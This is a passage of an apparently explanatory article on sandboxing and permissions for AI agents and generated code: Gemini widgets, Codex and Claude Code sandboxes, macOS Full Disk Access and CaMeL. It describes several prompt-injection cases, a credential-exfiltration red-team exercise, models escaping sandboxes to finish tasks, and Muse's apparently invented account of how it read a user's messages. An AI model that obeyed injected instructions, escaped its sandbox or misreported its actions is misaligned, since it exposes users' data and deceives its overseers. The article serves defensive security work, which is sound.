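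Actions can also give a document more authority than its drawing operations suggest. With a named action, the document supplies a name and sometimes a value, and the host app decides what to do. If the host accepts only "refresh", the document can do little. If it also accepted "send message", with the text and recipient as values, the host would be a confused deputy, because a bad document could use it to send messages.

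With the prepared request, which Android calls a PendingIntent, one app specifies an action, such as opening a particular calendar event, and gives another app a token for it. Whoever holds the token can trigger the action with the first app's identity and permissions, so the token is close to a capability. It is safest when the first app fixes every detail of the action and leaves none for the document to fill in.

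### Gemini holds the access

According to NeuronFeed's *Google launches Create My Widget for natural language Android customization*, the widgets get their information from the web and from the personal information that people keep in Google's services. A widget could show the user's next flight, for example. The article quotes Ben Greenwood, a product manager at Google, who compares the feature to an assistant who brings "the answer on repeat".

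Gemini has permission to read that information. Users can choose which apps it works with on a settings page called Connected Apps, according to Google's help pages. Google's October privacy notice (2026) covers information from those apps, including outside services, and from the user's search history. An earlier version from May (Google, 2026) also named contacts and call and message logs. These permissions apply to Gemini as a whole, so someone who connects her email for a flight widget may also make it available when Gemini builds a recipe widget. When Google announced the feature, it hadn't explained how users could control what a single widget receives, according to Gadget Hacks.

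Of the triangle's three corners, Google kept private data and the network and gave up unknown code, by moving the work that needs access into Gemini. This greatly reduces the harm that badly written widget code can do. It protects much less against prompt injection, because Gemini still reads emails and web pages written by strangers. A hostile email might make a flight widget show a fraudster's phone number as the airline's helpline, and the user has good reason to trust a widget on her own home screen.

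The damage could be greater if Gemini can take actions in other apps while it updates a widget. Google is separately extending Gemini's ability to order groceries and request rides in other apps, and it has tested functions that let AI agents send messages through the chat app KakaoTalk. Updating a widget requires none of these abilities. A safe design would let Gemini read only the sources the widget needs and return only the values to display, with no access to functions that buy or send things. Google hasn't published whether it keeps widget updates separate from those functions.

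The restriction also limits what people can make. A RemoteCompose document can show the total of last week's receipts, but it has no documented operation for creating a PDF. Gemini or another app would have to make the file and send it using its own permissions, so the difficult permissions would still have to be handled there. For a weather panel, Google's approach is safer than generated code and takes almost nothing away from the user.

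### Sharing and remixing widgets

Nothing's launch post for Essential Apps described Playground as a place to build, share and remix (adapt other people's creations), free from the limits of traditional app stores. In February the company postponed remixing inside Playground until the public release, though people without access to the builder could still download shared widgets. In July it paused publishing of new widgets. Android Authority's *Nothing launches Essential Apps for building apps right on your phone* (2026) describes the pause as a temporary measure to improve the creation tools.

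According to Thanish, users had to wait for approval before a widget appeared in Playground, but Nothing hasn't explained what reviewers check. The review mattered less during the beta because widgets had limited permissions, and a widget with no way to send data can't steal an address book. If Nothing gives shared widgets network access, reviewers will have to look for code that steals data. Automatic updates also shouldn't silently add network access to widgets that people installed for offline use.

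Remixing can pass malicious code from one person to the next without any of the remixers knowing. Nothing's builder changes only what the user asks for. This helps reliability, but a user who asks for a blue background also keeps any malicious code in the original widget. If she publishes her version, it carries her name, and her friends may trust it because they know her.

Comments in the original code can also mislead the model that edits it, because the model reads them even though the phone ignores them. A comment in a shared widget might contain an instruction to include the user's contacts in every news request. If the model followed it, the edited widget would be more dangerous than the one reviewers approved. A remix should therefore start with no permissions and go through review again, and the builder should show the new author any access the edit added.

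Sharing a widget can also expose its first author. Suppose a user asks for a widget that reminds her to take her tablets when she gets home. The model might write her address and the name of the medicine directly into the code. If she publishes the widget, everyone who downloads it receives both. She hasn't been careless, because she never sees the code. Before publishing, the builder could search the code for addresses, phone numbers and names from her contacts, and replace them with blanks for the next user to fill in.

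People could share a Google widget by passing on the request that produced it instead of the finished document, so the author's data wouldn't be shared. But the recipient's Gemini, which has access to her email and calendar, would follow instructions written by a stranger. A long request for a recipe widget could include a line telling Gemini to search her inbox, and she might not read far enough to see it.

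## Codex and Claude Code: sandboxes around code written during a task

Many generated programs are short scripts rather than apps or widgets. A coding agent, which is an AI model that can read files and run commands on a computer, often writes such a script partway through a task, runs it once and never uses it again. Two of the best-known coding agents are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The companies designed them for programmers, but users can also ask them to rename a thousand photos or turn a folder of receipts into a PDF.

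A user could read each script before it runs, but an agent may write dozens in an afternoon. Without a sandbox, each script has ambient authority, meaning it can use whatever files, passwords and network connection are available where it runs, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers.

Both products can therefore run these scripts in a process sandbox. The script runs as an ordinary process on the user's computer, and the operating system restricts what it can access.

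### What the operating system enforces

An agent's script can be in any language and can start other programs. Unlike WebAssembly code, it can also call the operating system directly, so the operating system has to check what it does. Suppose the user starts Codex in her Receipts folder and asks for a PDF:

1. The model writes a script and asks Codex to run it.
2. Codex turns its settings into rules for the operating system, such as "write only in this folder and the temporary folders".
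3. Codex starts the script under those rules, which also cover any program the script starts.
4. If the script tries to change a file somewhere else, the operating system refuses.

Four mechanisms do most of the enforcing. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, describes how Codex layers the Linux ones.

- Seatbelt, on macOS, controls which files, network connections and system services a program can use.
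- Namespaces, on Linux, control what a program can see, by giving it a separate view of the files, running programs and network.
- Seccomp, on Linux, controls which calls a program can make to the kernel.
- Landlock, on Linux, controls which files and folders a program can read or change.

In November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). Codex now uses seccomp with bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Landlock as a fallback. Claude Code also uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux.

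On Windows, the stronger of Codex's two sandboxes runs commands under separate accounts with few privileges. Polaris ran Excel in much the same way twenty years ago, but it did not restrict network access, which Codex does with firewall rules.

The two products differ in what happens if the user changes nothing. The table follows OpenAI's documentation for Codex and Anthropic's for Claude Code.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
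|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On in the default mode | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder and temporary folders | The working folder and a temporary folder |
| Network | Off | Only through a filter, whose list of allowed sites starts empty |
| If the system can't enforce the rules | Refuses to run the command | Runs commands unsandboxed, unless the user has changed a setting |
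| Windows without its Linux subsystem | Has its own sandbox | No sandbox |

Codex has safer defaults than Claude Code. Until a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, she has to rely on permission prompts and the model's judgement. If she turns it on but a required Linux package is missing, commands still run with her full access.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only the commands the model runs. Its tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs that connect it to other services run with the user's full access. Codex also has separate controls for connectors and browsing. To put a single boundary around everything, a user has to run the whole agent inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

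When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In the ordinary modes, the user has to approve this unless she has already written a rule that allows the command. A setting turns these retries off, which is sensible for anyone who can't judge the command, because it is easy to say yes to a question like "the PDF failed, try again without the sandbox?"

### Why files and the network both need limits

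Claude Code's default file rules protect better against damage than against leaks. A sandboxed command can write in only a few places, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. If a script in the Receipts folder had an open network connection, it could send the user's tax return to a stranger without changing anything on the disk. To block reading outside her working folders, she has to turn on a setting. OpenAI's documentation includes a similar custom profile for Codex.

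Limiting only network access also leaves a gap, because a script that can write anywhere could alter a program or settings file that something outside the sandbox uses later. That change might give an attacker the network access that the sandbox had blocked. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced the sandbox, makes this argument for limiting both file and network access. Claude Code still lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits, with a warning that commands may then be able to widen their own access.

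An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed how little protection the model's judgement can add. A researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. Its setup steps included reading a file of credentials and sending the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate for such attacks. The instruction came from the user herself, so the model had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, by keeping the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

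With both limits in place, an agent can run most commands without asking. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This should improve security as well as convenience, because users who face constant prompts tend to approve them without much thought. However, Anthropic gives no figure for how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### A proxy with a list of allowed sites

Turning the network off completely would stop many useful jobs, such as downloading a library that reads photos. Claude Code's answer is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the script's behalf:

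1. The script has no route of its own to the network. On Linux its network namespace isn't connected to anything, and on a Mac Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. The script asks the proxy to connect to a site.
3. The proxy looks for the site's name on the list of allowed sites.
4. If the name is there, the proxy makes the connection. Otherwise, it asks the user or refuses, depending on the settings.

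Software that doesn't support proxies fails to connect, even when its site is on the allowed list. This includes most programs that connect directly to a database. The failure is inconvenient, but it is also evidence that the block works even when a script doesn't use the proxy.

Codex has a similar proxy, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes network access and the proxy as two separate settings. A user can easily turn on the network without the proxy, which gives her scripts an unrestricted connection. She may not notice, as with Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers.

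A list of approved sites is also a coarse permission. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers because it has to contact them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

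Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that checks the key in each request and accepts only the one issued for that session. The company now treats putting a site on the list as allowing everything the site can do.

The proxy normally checks only the name of the site the script requests. It doesn't read encrypted traffic, and Anthropic acknowledges that code might be able to disguise its real destination.

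### Keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox

Claude Code has an optional feature called masking, which lets a script use the user's accounts without having the real passwords or keys. The script gets a meaningless placeholder instead. When it sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. If a bug writes the placeholder to a log or sends it to the wrong server, nobody can log in with it.

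The user has to name each secret she wants masked, because Claude Code has no built-in list. She also has to let the proxy decrypt the traffic so that it can find the text to replace. On Macs, masking a password stored in a file blocks access to the whole file, so a tool that needs the file stops working.

*Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper about another agent sandbox, lists several existing products, including the Anthropic software on which Claude Code's sandbox is built. It reports that, as far as its developers know, none of these products lets an agent use credentials that are kept outside the sandbox. That doesn't fit Claude Code's documentation, which describes credential masking in detail.

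Masking stops a script from copying a key but not from misusing it. If the key belongs to a mail account, the script can still use the proxy to send any mail the account allows. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code puts tighter limits on git, the tool programmers use to store and share versions of their code. The sandbox holds a credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks the requested action, such as whether changes are going to the permitted branch, before adding the real credential.

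OpenAI's cloud version of Codex instead makes passwords and keys available only while it installs the software a project needs. It removes them before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. This is simpler and safer than masking, but it rules out any job in which the agent itself has to log in somewhere.

### What each kind of boundary shares with the host

The computer that runs a sandbox is called its host. A script in a process sandbox shares the host's kernel and usually its files, with rules about which files it may use. If the script exploits a flaw in the kernel, it may get around all those rules.

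A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the network and other programs, but the program normally still uses the host's kernel. Google's gVisor puts an imitation kernel between the program and the host's kernel. The imitation kernel handles most of the program's requests itself and passes relatively few to the host's kernel.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, so a malicious program generally has to get past both that kernel and the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the usual virtual devices, so they start faster and have less code for an attacker to target. Firecracker, which runs microVMs, can start one in a few hundred milliseconds.

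In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on the same Linux server, each with its default settings. They ran 28 checks for details of the host visible inside the sandbox, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers. They also counted how many kinds of call each product made to the host's kernel during a trivial job and a heavier one that loaded data-analysis libraries.

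| Product | Type | Kernel the program uses | Host details leaked | Kinds of host call, light and heavy job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM | Its own | 0 | 13 and 13 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | 0 | 22 and 25 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | Its own | 1 | 5 and 8 |
| gVisor | Imitation kernel | The imitation | 2 | 33 and 41 |
| Daytona | Container | The host's | 10 | 57 and 62 |

The leaked details help an attacker identify the machine and its weaknesses, but they don't include the user's documents. The number of host calls matters more for a possible escape, because each kind of call leads to kernel code that might contain a flaw. The microVMs share the least with the host by both measures, and the container shares the most.

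Daytona is not representative of containers in general, however, because it starts its containers in a mode that disables several of the usual protections. A more carefully configured container would probably do better in some tests.

Another of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests ranked the sandboxes differently. It checked whether a program could reach 14 operating-system features that past attacks had exploited. A program could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. Reaching one is less serious in a microVM than in a container, because most of these features belong to the virtual machine's own kernel. Still, arrakis scored worst partly because it let programs use the processor's support for running further virtual machines, which they seldom need.

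Maintenance differed too. In May 2026 arrakis still used a version of its virtual-machine software last updated in February 2025. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking, and their results support that decision, because a neglected microVM may be a worse choice than a well-maintained gVisor even though a microVM is the stronger design.

They didn't test process sandboxes such as those in Codex and Claude Code. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, says the comparison between Seatbelt and a microVM still needs its own study. We therefore have no measurement of how much safety a user would gain by moving her scripts from Seatbelt to a microVM. The case for the microVM rests on its design, which doesn't expose the host's kernel directly to the script.

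Anthropic isolates code differently for different users. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. Claude Code uses a process sandbox because programmers need their own tools and can usually judge commands. Cowork's users often can't judge commands, so it runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders they select. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also recommends a virtual machine for Claude Code users who need the strongest separation.

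The virtual machine caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't report the error. Anthropic moved the agent outside but kept the code it writes inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation blocks access from outside too.

Even a virtual machine doesn't protect a folder if the user has shared it with the machine and allowed code to change it. Cowork can therefore share a folder as read-only, or let code change files but not delete them.

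### Files that outlast the sandbox

Researchers reported in July 2026 that trusted programs outside a sandbox can act on files written inside it. Codex and Claude Code both protect some of the folders where this is most dangerous, including their own settings, even when the rest of the working folder is writable. OpenAI also advises users to treat scripts and startup files written by an agent as sensitive, because someone may later run them outside the sandbox.

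The weekly receipt job has this problem even without an attacker. If the user has her computer's ordinary scheduler run the script every Friday, it runs outside Codex or Claude Code with all of her authority, so a mistake in it could do anything she can do. The sandbox limits applied only to the session in which the model wrote the script. To limit the scheduled job, she would need to run it in a sandbox too, with its own list of allowed folders and connections.

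### When the model is a skilled attacker

The model that writes the code may itself be a skilled attacker, according to results published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Models have improved quickly at such attacks. Earlier that year, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult group.

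Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of attack skill defined in the company's safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Even if the user only asks for a PDF, a hidden instruction in a web page could get the model to use its skills against them. The model might also try to get around a restriction that keeps it from finishing its task. Anthropic has seen its own models "helpfully" escape a sandbox for this reason. With less capable models, a flaw in a sandbox was dangerous mainly if a human attacker had already found it, but a more capable model might find the flaw itself while it works.

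The boundary therefore needs to suit the model as well as the job. A process sandbox is a reasonable choice for a short script that straightens the user's own scans, with no network access and someone watching. For an agent that reads strangers' email all night, an up-to-date virtual machine is better, with no passwords inside and only the files the agent needs. If the files on the host are valuable enough, the agent can run on a separate computer that doesn't hold them.

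## Full Disk Access on the Mac: when one permission covers everything

Most people run AI agents on the computer that holds their mail, messages and photos. macOS keeps this data from most programs, even those that run outside a sandbox. But a user can remove most of that protection for an app by granting it a single permission, Full Disk Access. In September 2026 a journalist reported that an AI agent had read his private messages, and within days Apple announced that it would change how Mac users grant this permission.

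### What macOS protects

The ordinary Unix check lets a program open any file that belongs to the user who started it. For private data, macOS adds a check that depends on the app. Developers call this system TCC, short for Transparency, Consent and Control.

| Data | What happens when an app outside the sandbox first tries to read it |
|---|---|
| Documents, Desktop, Downloads, iCloud Drive, network drives | macOS asks the user |
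| Contacts, calendars, photo library | macOS asks the user, separately for each |
| Mail, messages, Safari browsing history | macOS refuses without asking |
| Private folders of another developer's apps | macOS 15 and 26 ask the user; macOS 27 refuses |

Apple has required consent for the folders in the top row since macOS 10.15, which came out in 2019.

With Full Disk Access, an app can open nearly all of this without further permission requests. Apple warns in a support document, quoted in Heer's *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (2026), that the app can read, change, delete and export messages, emails, photos and data from other people's accounts on the same Mac. The permission doesn't cover the camera or microphone, which have their own switches.

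Until recently, an app with Full Disk Access could edit the database where macOS records the user's privacy decisions, and so give itself more permissions. According to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a post on a Mac developer's blog, macOS 27 (Golden Gate) moves that database out of the reach of such apps.

A Mac app outside the sandbox can normally use the network as well. If such an app has Full Disk Access and nobody has read its code, it has all three corners of Komoroske's triangle.

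### How a script inherits the permission

macOS gives these permissions to apps, but a generated program is often just a script that another app starts. macOS then applies the permissions of the app it considers responsible for the script. Suppose the user once gave Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's app for typing commands, because a backup command needed it:

1. Months later, she starts a coding agent in Terminal and asks for a PDF of her receipts.
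2. The agent writes a script and runs it.
3. The script tries to open the database that holds her messages, because of a bug or a planted instruction.
4. macOS finds that Terminal is responsible for the script and that Terminal has Full Disk Access.
5. The script opens the database, and no prompt appears.

She approved Terminal, which Apple wrote, for a job she understood. She made no decision about the script, which didn't exist yet. The same can happen if she gives the permission to an agent with its own app, because macOS usually treats the agent's scripts as part of that app.

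macOS is designed this way because a single typed command can start several small programs with names few people would recognise, and Terminal would be unusable if macOS asked about each one. But the design brings back ambient authority for every program that Terminal starts.

macOS is stricter when one app tries to control another. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes writing a test in which his own app tried to make Terminal read the messages database for it. macOS showed a prompt asking whether his app could control Terminal. An unrelated app therefore can't quietly borrow Terminal's access, but a script that runs inside Terminal gets it automatically.

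A process sandbox, such as the Seatbelt rules that Codex and Claude Code use, can still block the script. But Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost everything by default, so whether a script can read the user's messages may depend on whether Terminal has Full Disk Access. The simplest precaution is to run agents from an app that has never had Full Disk Access.

### What happened with Muse

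In late September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine Inc., reported that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read and uploaded his private messages without permission. He wrote that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connection turned on in Muse's settings.

Meta denied that Muse had done this without his consent. Andy Stone, the company's vice president of communications, said Muse could read messages only when both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages Connector in Muse were on.

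Reece tested part of this on his own Mac, using his own app, which runs outside the sandbox like Muse. When he added code to read the messages database, macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, tried to reproduce Aten's experience and concluded that Aten must have granted the permission at some point. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing. A later column by Aten seemed to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages.

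If so, macOS may have a flaw, as Heer points out. Another possibility is that Muse had copied the messages while it had access.

Muse's explanation to Aten was that it had read his notifications, but Reece believes this was made up. An agent's account of what it did is poor evidence, and a log kept by the operating system would have been much more useful.

The tests make it very likely that Full Disk Access was on at some point, but they don't establish who turned on the Messages Connector. The two settings offer very different protection because macOS enforces Full Disk Access, while Muse's own software enforces the connector. Once a user has granted Full Disk Access, declining the connector protects her messages only if Meta's software works correctly and respects her choice. Even with the connector off, Muse could read the database because of a bug, or a script it generated could do so.

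### Apple's new controls

On 2 October Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would soon require "very explicit user action". It wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without those people fully understanding it, and that more capable AI agents would increase the risk. Apple didn't name Meta, though Heer thought the post was clearly a response to Aten's story. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, noted that the company gave no date or details.

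The details came on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, goes through the new procedure:

1. The user opens the Full Disk Access list in System Settings, clicks a plus button and finds the app on her disk. She can no longer drag the app into the list.
2. A dialog appears. Its default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders she picks.
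3. If she clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead, she has to click a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach.
4. Only then can she click "Turn On Full Disk Access". She also has to enter her password and confirm the change.

Afterwards, a red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings for files and folders.

The folder choice is the most useful part for generated programs. If Terminal can reach only two protected folders, a script that inherits its permissions can reach only those two. But the permission still belongs to Terminal, so every script gets both folders whether it needs them or not. Tsai would also like a read-only option, which would let the receipt program read photos but not delete them.

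In this version, apps could not tell macOS which folders they needed. They had to send the user to System Settings with instructions, and Apple advised anyone unsure which folders to choose to contact the developer. The third test version seems to fix this with a feature called Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could reach.

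Apple is also changing a separate permission that lets one app control others. In macOS 27.2, a single switch covers sending email, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard and much else. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a report that users will be able to let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they can also make an app ask every time it needs access.

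On 6 December, macOS 27.3 was still in testing, so most Mac users had none of these controls. The update also leaves existing permissions in force. Someone who gave Terminal Full Disk Access three years ago won't see the new dialog, and her agent's scripts will keep inheriting the permission unless she turns it off.

### Objections from people who need the access

Apple said in an October post that Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work properly. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called this "nonsense" after checking his own MacBook. Only a handful of the apps with the permission were backup apps. The others included a launcher, a news reader, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and an American football game from Apple's subscription service. Voorhees agreed that AI agents were risky, but worried that Apple would restrict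 long-established tools as well.

His list also supports Apple's side of the argument. It includes a football game, which shouldn't need to read its player's email. This suggests that even an expert user can grant the permission too freely.

Developers have complained that the warnings make ordinary software look malicious. Most of these complaints concern the permission to control other apps, which several small utilities need for a single function. Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026) collects several. Maccy, for example, stores copied text and needs the permission only to simulate pressing Command-V. macOS has no narrower permission for pasting, so users have to approve far more than Maccy uses. Wojciech Kulik, another developer, counted nine clicks to grant the permission and argued that the dialog frightens people without explaining what it is for.

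These complaints matter for security too. If a clipboard tool and an AI agent trigger the same alarming dialog, the dialog doesn't help the user tell them apart, and she gets used to clicking through it for harmless tools. The Mac writer John Gruber made a similar point about a new menu-bar symbol that appears whenever one app controls another. He sees it so often for tools he trusts that he expects to miss it when something is wrong.

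Other people worry about competition, because Apple's assistant, Siri, can already read much of the same data without this procedure. According to Heer, Siri in macOS 27 has access to an app unless the user excludes it. Heer doubts that Apple made the change to protect Siri, but thinks few people will accept a frightening warning to give another company's agent access when Siri needs no approval.

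Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects the opposite effect. People who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with their whole disk may be willing to try an agent that macOS limits to a few folders. He admits that this depends on the companies supporting limited access. If an agent doesn't work without Full Disk Access, users would still have to choose between granting it and not using the agent.

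### Refusing without asking

macOS 27 itself, which is already on sale with new Macs and available as an update, takes a different approach to the private folders of other developers' apps. Since macOS 15, a program that tried to open one of these folders had caused a prompt. According to the release notes quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS 27 refuses the request and shows nothing. The user can allow access later in System Settings, if she knows to look there. Apps from the same developer can still share data.

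This is safer for someone running code that nobody has read. If a generated program tries to read her notes app's data by mistake, it gets nothing, and she can't let it in by clicking "Allow" to dismiss a dialog. A malicious program can't keep asking until she agrees, either. She may also pay more attention to the remaining prompts if there are fewer of them.

But the user also learned from the prompt that something had tried to get in. Without it, the user sees neither an attempted theft nor an ordinary bug. A legitimate tool that imports notes from a rival app or backs up every app's data may also skip the folders without the user noticing. Two apps can even stop sharing data because one of them was sold to another company, although nobody changed their code.

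The failure is hard for software to recognise. When a program asks macOS for the location of a shared folder, it receives a normal-looking address even if it has no right to use the folder. macOS refuses access only when the program tries to read the files, and the error can make them look missing. A coding agent that sees this error might create an empty replacement or advise the user to turn on Full Disk Access. Turning it on would probably work, but it would open the user's whole disk to solve a problem with one folder. Apple itself suggests Full Disk Access as a temporary workaround for programs that aren't packaged as apps.

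macOS 27 also protects some folders of apps that run outside the sandbox, using a list that Apple chose. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that Terminal could no longer open the folder with Firefox's settings but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. Some users objected that they sometimes need to edit or restore Firefox's files by hand. A fixed list can't include a program that a model wrote this morning, so a generated diary app might leave its entries open to every other generated program.

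A better system for generated programs would silently refuse unexpected requests, log them where the user can see them, and still let her grant access to a file by choosing it. macOS already grants access this way through its Open dialog.

### Do people read permission requests?

Apple's new dialog is based on the assumption that people make better decisions with more information and more time. The best-known early evidence, from *Android Permissions* (2012), is discouraging. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android then showed before installing an app. It listed everything the app could do, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel.

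Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The researchers concluded that the warnings didn't help most people make correct decisions, although a minority did notice and understand them.

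Android has since replaced that screen for sensitive permissions with prompts that appear while the app is running, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to phones today. The laboratory group was also small, and the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they had read. The comprehension result is still relevant to the Mac, because a person can read every word of a warning and not know what they are allowing. Apple's count of reachable emails may help, since "41,000 emails" is easier to grasp than "protected data", but the user can't tell from the count whether the app needs them.

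Newer figures come from programmers, who should understand the requests better than most people. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users auto-approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. To measure how well prompts work, researchers would need to know what share of harmful requests people refused, which the 93% figure doesn't show. The growth in automatic approval is better evidence that the prompts take more effort than users think they are worth, though experienced users may also have learned which jobs are safe to run unsupervised.

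### Two hundred questions a day

A system could avoid permissions as broad as Full Disk Access by asking about every file. Suppose a user has thirty generated programs, ten of them run on a typical day, and each opens 20 files:

10 programs × 20 files = 200 requests a day

If each prompt took five seconds to answer, she would spend almost 17 minutes a day on them. Over 16 waking hours, a prompt would interrupt her about every five minutes. If one request in a thousand were harmful, she would see one roughly every five days, and it would look much like the rest. Answering the prompts from a script that renamed a thousand photos would take her another 83 minutes. The receipt program would get no answer if she were out on Friday.

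Now suppose each program needs one permission to read a folder and another to save its results in one place, and the system stores her answers. Thirty programs would require 60 decisions. If she created one new program a day, she would get two requests a day, both while she was thinking about what that program was for.

The drawback is that each answer covers more, and a mistaken one stays in effect until she corrects it. Still, a person can think carefully about two requests a day, and a mistake would expose one folder rather than the whole disk.

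## Tracked capabilities and CaMeL: checking where data can go

A program with permission to read a folder of receipts and to send mail can mail the receipts to anyone, because access control checks each action separately. The folder choice in macOS 27.3 doesn't prevent this, because it limits what an app can read, not what the app does with the contents.

Sandboxes have the same gap. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private file and then sends text to a cloud AI model. The agent needs to do both for its work, so the sandbox has to allow both, but the sandbox doesn't check whether the text came from the file.

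A narrow function that sends files only to the user's accountant limits who receives the PDF but doesn't check what is in it. Information-flow control, a more general method, sets rules on where data may go after a program has read it.

### How labels spread

An information-flow system attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to everything the program computes from that data. Before data leaves, the system checks whether its label allows the destination.

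Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of label. One lists the people who may read the data. If a program combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the user and her accountant may read her receipts, and the user and her sister may read a holiday budget. For a report that draws on both, the calculation is:

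{user, accountant} ∩ {user, sister} = {user}

The other kind of label records whether the data is trusted. The user's request is trusted, but a web page or a stranger's email isn't. Anything a program computes from untrusted data is untrusted too.

These rules are deliberately cautious. A report that took only one date from the holiday budget would get the same label as one that copied all of it, because the system can't measure how much the date reveals about the budget.

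Language models make labelling harder, because any word a model writes might depend on anything it has read. FIDES, a system described in the 2025 paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses the same two kinds of label. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES combines the labels of everything its planning model has seen and checks each action against the result. After the model reads one untrusted email, every action it proposes counts as untrusted.

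### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL avoids this problem by never showing the planning model any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

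1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is software that runs a program one step at a time, fetches the email. It labels the email with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
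4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy. If the user's rules already trust the address, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask her.

Willison proposed the two separate models in 2023, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that they weren't enough by themselves. A hidden instruction in the email can't make the second model send anything, but it can make that model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL catches this at step 5 because the address still has the email's label.

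CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are labels on data that record where a value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels to decide whether to allow an action. Unlike a key in KeyKOS, which gives the program that holds it the right to do something, a CaMeL label grants no right to act.

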